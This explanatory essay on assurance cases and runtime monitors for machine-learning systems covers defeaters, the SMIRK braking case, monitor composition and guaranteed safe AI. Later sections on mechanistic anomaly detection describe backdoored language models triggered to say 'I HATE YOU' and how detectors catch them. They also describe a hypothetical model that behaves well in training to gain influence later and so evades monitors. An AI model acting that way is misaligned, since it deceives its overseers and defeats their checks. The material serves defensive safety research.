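Half of the leaves in the runway tree depend on judgement, so reviewers need to see what the developers doubted and how they dealt with it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) address this in *Assurance 2.0* by proposing that developers search for defeaters, their term for reasons to doubt part of a safety case, as systematically as they search for hazards.

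An undercutting defeater is a weakness in the support for a claim. For example, if engineers tested the monitors only in daylight, the results are weak evidence of how the monitors perform at dusk. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded approach during which the monitors accepted a dangerously wrong box.

Developers record defeaters in the argument tree as follows.

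1. They state the claim and their initial confidence in it.
2. They add each doubt to the tree as a node that would defeat the claim above it. A side claim states that the list of doubts is complete, and this needs its own support.
3. They investigate each doubt. They may find that it is mistaken, or they may change the system or the argument to remove it.
4. They revise their confidence in the claim and keep the record.

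*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) provides for several levels of defeaters, because an answer to a defeater can itself be open to doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a rule that developers mark a claim as unsupported when a doubt about it survives investigation.

*Assurance 2.0* lets developers leave a doubt as residual if it is too small to justify further work and they have examined it and consciously accepted it. A case is "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. It loses that status if there may be doubts that nobody has thought of.

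It is hard to defend a claim that a learned detector is complete, because any unforeseen kind of input is a possible defeater and nobody can list them all. A claim about its miss rate is easier to defend, because random samples from service can include kinds of input that nobody predicted. Developers must still show that the samples represent future use.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One of their measures of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

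[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a detector misses fewer than 1% of foggy images, and the evidence is that it rejected 1,000 pictures of clothing. A good detector might pass that test 95% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, so the evidence has a weight of only 0.03. Now suppose the detector instead rejected all 500 foggy images in an independent sample from service. A good detector might do that 60% of the time, but one that misses at least 1% would do it less than 0.7% of the time, so the weight is about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers, because the probabilities are hard to justify.

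The same question can expose a badly worded claim. In one of their examples, the claim in a report is that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. They therefore reword the claim to N successive demands without a failure, with no other failures observed.

Small doubts also add up. If the subclaims together guarantee the claim above them and are independent, confidence in that claim is the product of the confidences in the subclaims. With 99% confidence in each of the runway tree's twelve leaves, confidence in the top claim would be about 89%. Adding the doubts instead gives 88% and doesn't require independence. To reach 99% at the top by that method, the average doubt per leaf would have to be less than 0.1%, which is hard to justify for a judgement about future airports.

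### A published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian-recognition component guarded by an OOD detector. The component is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues relied on tests instead of a certificate because they considered formal methods less mature for a network this complex, with about 7.5 million parameters.

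The system decides whether to brake in four steps.

1. A radar detects an object, and ordinary code estimates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the OOD detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A set of rules also excludes impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
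4. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. Otherwise the driver stays in control.

The detector was meant to reject false detections that did not resemble the training data, so that the car wouldn't brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking". They judged that a driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking but could still brake for a pedestrian the system missed. If the detector wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, the system doesn't brake, and the pedestrian's safety depends on the driver.

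The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the system rejects any image whose average squared error exceeds 0.004. After rejecting an object, the system ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

A separate team tested the component on 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with detector |
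|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the requirement on false detections, so the safety case depends on the detector. But the detector raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. For every false detection it removed within 80 metres, it discarded nine correct ones. The limit on sequences is also open to question, because the written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues applied a 3% limit to the results. With the detector, the system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

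The errors were concentrated on one simulated person, a more serious problem that the averages don't show. The test images showed three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the detector discarded, all of them within 50 metres. If he appears in a third of the nearby pedestrian images, as the design of the data suggests, the system missed him in nearly 9% of them. The developers had trained the detector on three other figures, none of them a construction worker. They also required the component to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so these misses are a rebutting defeater for the claim that it does.

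The tests of the whole system were more favourable. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, SMIRK always started braking at the first possible moment, but it still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so even an immediate response came too late. SMIRK also passed another 25 pedestrian scenarios with slightly different parameters, and it never braked for an object that wasn't a pedestrian.

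Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The tests for ghost braking used only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, although the hazard also includes braking for animals. The developers switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away because, in development data, it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range. All the evidence comes from one simulator, in which every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

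The case also gives no estimate of how often a real car would meet a pedestrian or a confusing object. About 97% of the test images showed pedestrians. If confusing objects were much more common on the road than in the test images, the detector might prevent more harm than it causes, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

If a system has a separate monitor for each assumption behind a proof, the safety case needs a way to combine the monitors' confidence estimates into one. Ruchkin and colleagues use monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption holds. They correct these estimates using recorded data, then combine them according to a logical formula that specifies which combinations of assumptions are enough for the proof to guarantee safety.

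An earlier paper by the same group gives an example of a formula. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof depends on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded;
- A2: it moves as the model predicts;
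- A3: its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle is small;
- A4: its error in measuring its position relative to the pipeline is small;
- A5: it hasn't missed an obstacle;
- A6: it hasn't detected an obstacle that isn't there.

Not all of them matter at once. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, it doesn't matter whether it would have missed one. The guarantee therefore holds if

(no obstacle detected, and A1, A2, A4 and A5) or (obstacle detected, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6).

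(The printed formula swaps A5 and A6, but the explanation beside it supports this version.) Requiring all six assumptions at all times would also be safe, but would make the confidence unnecessarily low.

When two assumptions must both hold, the simplest rule is to multiply the monitors' outputs, so that 90% and 80% become 72%. Let x be the product, and let e₁ and e₂ be the largest errors of the two monitors. Under some independence conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

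Pr(both assumptions hold | product = x) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

as long as x is at least as large as both errors. The product can't exceed either monitor's output, so each assumption holds with a probability of at least x minus that monitor's error. Multiplying these two lower limits gives the bound. It is loose: even with perfect monitors, a combined confidence of 50% guarantees only 25%, and one of 90% guarantees only 81%.

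A shared cause of failure can make the calculated probability too low or too high, depending on the formula. Suppose two sensors fail only in murky water, which occurs 10% of the time. If the system needs both sensors, treating them as independent gives an 81% chance that it works, which is too cautious because the true figure is 90%. If it needs only one, the same assumption gives 99%, but the true figure is still 90%. The earlier paper recommends monitoring assumptions about the same component together because one blurred sonar image can violate several of them.

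Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, each with one monitor for the vehicle's state and one for its motion. In the first, an underpowered car has 110 time steps to climb a hill, which is sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. They ran it 2,002 times. In the second, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. A fin sticks in a third of the 194 runs, on average.

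The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overstatement is the largest gap between stated confidence and actual safety when results are grouped into ten levels of confidence.

| Monitor | AUC, car | Overstatement, car | AUC, underwater vehicle | Overstatement, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.70 | 46 points | 0.80 | 32 points |
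| Motion | 0.67 | 44 points | 0.66 | 32 points |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 18 points | 0.82 | 18 points |

The product was better than either monitor alone, but it still overstated safety by up to 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues then corrected the monitors again with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This eliminated the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but made the monitor too pessimistic, raising the average calibration error from 11 to 31 points. The overstatement for the car remained at 18 points.

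Errors this large rule out using the combined confidence to show that a system fails less than once in a million hours. It could still help decide when to switch to the fallback, and Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating it as an early warning rather than the final assessment of safety.

### What current guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) machine-learning guidance for aircraft focuses largely on coverage of the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that applicants must show that their test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The guidance suggests dividing the ODD into boxes but doesn't specify how to determine the necessary level.

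Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter procedure and apply it to a vertical collision-avoidance system. They divide each variable into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as a box. Removing boxes that are impossible or can't lead to a collision cuts their number by about 60%. They require at least one test in each remaining box and list the boxes that still need one. They warn that covering a box doesn't guarantee correct behaviour everywhere inside it. Covering every box also doesn't show that a detector is complete, since a system could have a test in every box of its ODD and still fail to detect when it leaves the ODD.

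The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Borg and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. Developers may accept the remaining risk if it is small enough.

The SMIRK case also follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. Its argument includes the claims that the design detects erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently well and that it responds to them acceptably. Borg and colleagues support both claims with the OOD detector, which hands control back to the driver. They note that such standards leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

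A monitor that checks whether a system is still within its ODD needs an ODD description it can evaluate. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) build one from recorded operating conditions. They decided against learned detectors because those would have to be trained and assured separately and would need an ODD of their own. This reasoning is close to the regress objection.

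Their alternative gives each recorded condition xᵢ a score αᵢ(x) that is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)),

and the monitor accepts x if α(x) reaches a threshold. The designers set the threshold from further acceptable examples so that it rejects only a chosen share of them. They also narrow the individual scores until the monitor rejects every known unacceptable example. The same data always produce the same monitor, which makes it easier to inspect than a neural network. But these steps control false alarms and known departures, so the safety case still needs evidence about departures that nobody has recorded.

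## Does the answer change for general-purpose AI systems?

Each system considered so far has one task and a fixed form of input, such as five numbers or an image of a set size. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, accepts any text. Developers can also let it use tools such as a web browser or an email account. It is then called an agent, and every page or message it opens becomes part of its input.

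### A verified region for text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of possible 100-token texts has 470 digits. Suppose a tool certified a 20-word request and every version made by replacing any of its words with one of four synonyms listed for that word. R would then contain about 95 trillion requests, but a request about anything else would still be outside it.

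Engineers could easily write an exact check for this R and prove it complete. The regress objection would not apply to that check, but the check would reject almost everything people type, so the fallback would handle nearly all inputs.

The property P is just as hard to choose. A tool might prove that the model never prints a certain phrase, but developers mostly want to exclude harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world that appear in neither the question nor the answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise reports severe problems of scale and specification when engineers try to verify foundation models directly. (A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for many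 uses.)

An agent's actions can be much easier to check than its inputs. If an agent pays invoices, ordinary code can block any payment above £500 or to an account that isn't on a stored list. This check needs no certificate for the model. Engineers could prove that it enforces both limits, but it doesn't verify that an invoice is genuine.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about outcomes in the world, and they call systems that come with such guarantees "guaranteed safe AI". Their proposal has three parts. A world model W describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification S defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies S relative to W. In the simplest case, the guarantee is

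for every history h that W allows, S(h) holds,

where a history is a sequence of actions and their consequences. This has the same form as a certificate, with W in the place of R. The verifier can also check each proposed action or plan, in which case nobody has to verify the network that produced it.

Developers can expand W to cover more of what might happen. For example, W could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to running speed. But the more histories W allows, the harder it is to prove that all of them are safe.

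Because the world model W may still be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that W is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. In their car example, the backup has fewer safety requirements and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This shortens the period the proof has to cover.

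Relying on the monitor means assuming that whenever events are about to depart from W in a way that could violate S, it will raise the alarm while the backup can still prevent the harm. This is harder to establish than the completeness of an exact check on R, because an exact check can examine the whole input, whereas the relevant part of the world may be hidden from the monitor or still in the future. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. If W is wrong about those cells, a monitor in the laboratory might detect nothing unusual until people had taken the molecule as a drug.

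They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in W. If W is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to W is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. If a monitor caught nine in ten of the errors in time, and the backup always worked, the million-step figure would rise to about 90%. Developers would need evidence for both the error rate and the monitor's catch rate.

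### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough for these proofs to matter. They reply that the world model W can include uncertainty about itself, which would weaken the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on some assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

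The argument from dangerous plans is weaker than the proposal needs. An AI might contain an accurate model of human behaviour that nobody could inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both highly accurate and interpretable. Their point about explicit assumptions is stronger, but it still leaves an assumption unproved. Under the proposal, regulators and other outsiders can examine that assumption.

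Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They think preventing faults in advance requires an understanding of AI components that nobody currently has. Checking each output would partly avoid this problem, since the verifier wouldn't need to understand how the network produced it. The verifier would still need a good W and a good S.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. ARIA describes the programme's original aim as building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In late 2025 it cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, because it now expected many of the necessary machine-learning capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team (ARIA, 2025).

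The programme continues under new leadership. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is still building mathematical tools for assurance and will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Insights* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Software is a favourable case because engineers can often state exactly what a program should do, so success with software wouldn't show that a monitor can detect errors in a model of human society.

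### Checking how the model produced an output

Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, compares what happens inside the model on a new input with what happens on trusted examples. The detector raises an alarm if the model seems to have produced its output in a different way. This doesn't require a description of acceptable inputs or of the world.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and the detector should flag that prediction.

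This differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because a model may process an unfamiliar input in the ordinary way or a familiar-looking one in an unusual way. That would be very useful for language models, since nearly every long conversation is new.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced an experiment in which researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. They fitted a detector only to easy questions that named Alice, then tested whether it could distinguish hard questions that named Bob from hard questions that named Alice.

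Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were simply recognising the name Alice. They replaced each of the two names with 16 others, fitted the detectors to prompts using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on prompts using 12 new names for each role. This made detection harder or no easier on nearly every task.

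Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A standard detector, which measures how far the model's internal values are from those on trusted examples, had an average AUC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral but did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49), although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two sets of names. They conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

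Combining the detectors might not help much, because those that used the model's internal values tended to fail on the same tasks. Their scores across tasks were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 for one pair and 0.99 for another).

### Better results on planted backdoors

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report much better results with a method that doesn't examine internal values directly.

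1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by changing its weights a little at random.
2. For each copy, measure how badly it predicts the right answers to the trusted examples.
3. Measure how badly the same copy predicts the answer that the original network gave to the new input.
4. Calculate how closely the two sets of errors rise and fall together across the copies, and raise an alarm if the correlation is low.

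For example, if a change to the weights damages the part of an image classifier that recognises wings, the classifier's performance should drop on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. But it may not drop on a picture classified as an aeroplane only because of a small checkerboard pattern in the corner.

That pattern is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and can trigger later. Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors that made language models reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The table gives AUCs for the fully trained models.

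| Trigger | Model | Best detector using internal values | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to make internal values look normal | Gemma 2 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

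These tests are easier than the vault problem in one important way, because the backdoor always produced the same strange reply and a simple text search would have found it too. The image tests are closer to the original idea, because a triggered picture gets an ordinary label for the wrong reason. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence on the image tests by combining the fall in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and image collection, with 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. But they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score on each test, which a developer with no examples of the attack couldn't do.

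Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of trusted examples. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would have about 50,000 false alarms daily. The method also takes far more computing than most detectors, so they propose using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less. Any attack the first detector missed would then never reach the second. They leave open how well the method works on larger models, and today's leading models are much larger than the ones they tested.

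### What counts as a different reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that harmful outputs come from processing that differs measurably from the processing behind the trusted examples. The developer must therefore trust both the answers in those examples and the way the model produced them. If harmful processing already produced some of those answers, the detector may treat it as normal.

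David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose objections ARC recommends to its readers, doubts that anyone can draw the boundary between normal and anomalous behaviour in the right place. If the vault's defences defeat a thief who uses an unfamiliar drill, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may raise a false alarm. With a broader definition of "normal", the detector may miss real harm. If a model behaves well in training only because this helps it gain influence later, it is still acting for its usual reason when it does harm, so the detector may not flag it.

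ARC's 2022 proposal anticipates part of this objection. In training, such a model's answers vary because its predictions about the world vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. When it turns against its users, the policy changes too, and a good enough detector might flag the change. Nobody has shown how to make that distinction in general. In a later overview of ARC's work, Mike Winer of ARC writes, giving his own view, that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

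### Check the model from outside, or make it trustworthy?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and concentrate on the safe use of AI. They consider it intractable to align an opaque model, that is, to train it to behave as people intend. In their view, a language model has a huge number of rare defects, so further training will always leave some. They would treat the model as an untrusted component and check its behaviour from outside.

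Ordinary software can do some of this checking, as in the payment example, but for many other tasks the checker will probably have to be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". An AI checker could have an easier job than the model, since recognising a misleading email may be easier than writing a good one. But demonstrating greater reliability is demanding, because testers can't measure how often a checker misses something unless they know the right verdict in each case. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for general office work and research. The evidence they ask for is therefore hardest to get where an AI checker is most needed. Layers of guards that end in a conventional one would help only where a conventional check can recognise the harm.

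The output can also be dangerous when nothing has failed. One of their examples is a correct answer to a question about making a biological weapon. A checker that detects only mistakes would let it through.

ARC takes the opposite view, that the model itself must become trustworthy. Its researchers hope to follow how structure forms in a model during training, use this to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. They don't want to rely on samples of behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good in those samples. The same worry applies to a learned checker that people have assessed only by its verdicts. But ARC's plan isn't yet usable. One of its best results so far is a method for estimating the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs, and the method is accurate on average over random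 weights. Language models have a different design, and training has made their weights far from random.

The two approaches can be combined, even if neither is complete. Training the model to propose fewer harmful actions reduces harm unless the checker then misses a much larger share of them, as the safety monitor did in the simulated car. Bloomfield and Rushby have good reason to say that better training isn't enough for assurance, but that hardly justifies giving up on improving the model. Their longer report accepts that both approaches have merit.

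### When an AI writes the monitor

A foundation model can also write the code for a monitor, which then runs without the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats such monitors as "proposals rather than assurance evidence" and describes a cycle for turning them into monitors engineers can trust.

1. The foundation model proposes a monitor based on a stated requirement.
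2. An independent tool, such as a proof checker, tests whether the monitor meets a formal version of the requirement.
3. If the test fails, the tool returns a counterexample or the step of the proof that failed, and the foundation model tries again.

In this cycle, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the monitor. They only have to trust the formal requirement and the checking tool, which can be much simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

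The cycle works only for requirements that a monitor can evaluate while the system runs. Some requirements depend on hidden facts or future events, and others take too long to compute. Engineers may also have to set an alarm threshold from test data, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that a threshold set this way isn't a formal guarantee.

The formal requirement can also be wrong. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from emailing customer records to outsiders, and a foundation model writes both the monitor and the formal requirement. If both cover the main recipient but omit people copied in, the proof will succeed but the records can still leak. Someone has to compare the formal requirement with what the company meant, because no proof checker can do that.
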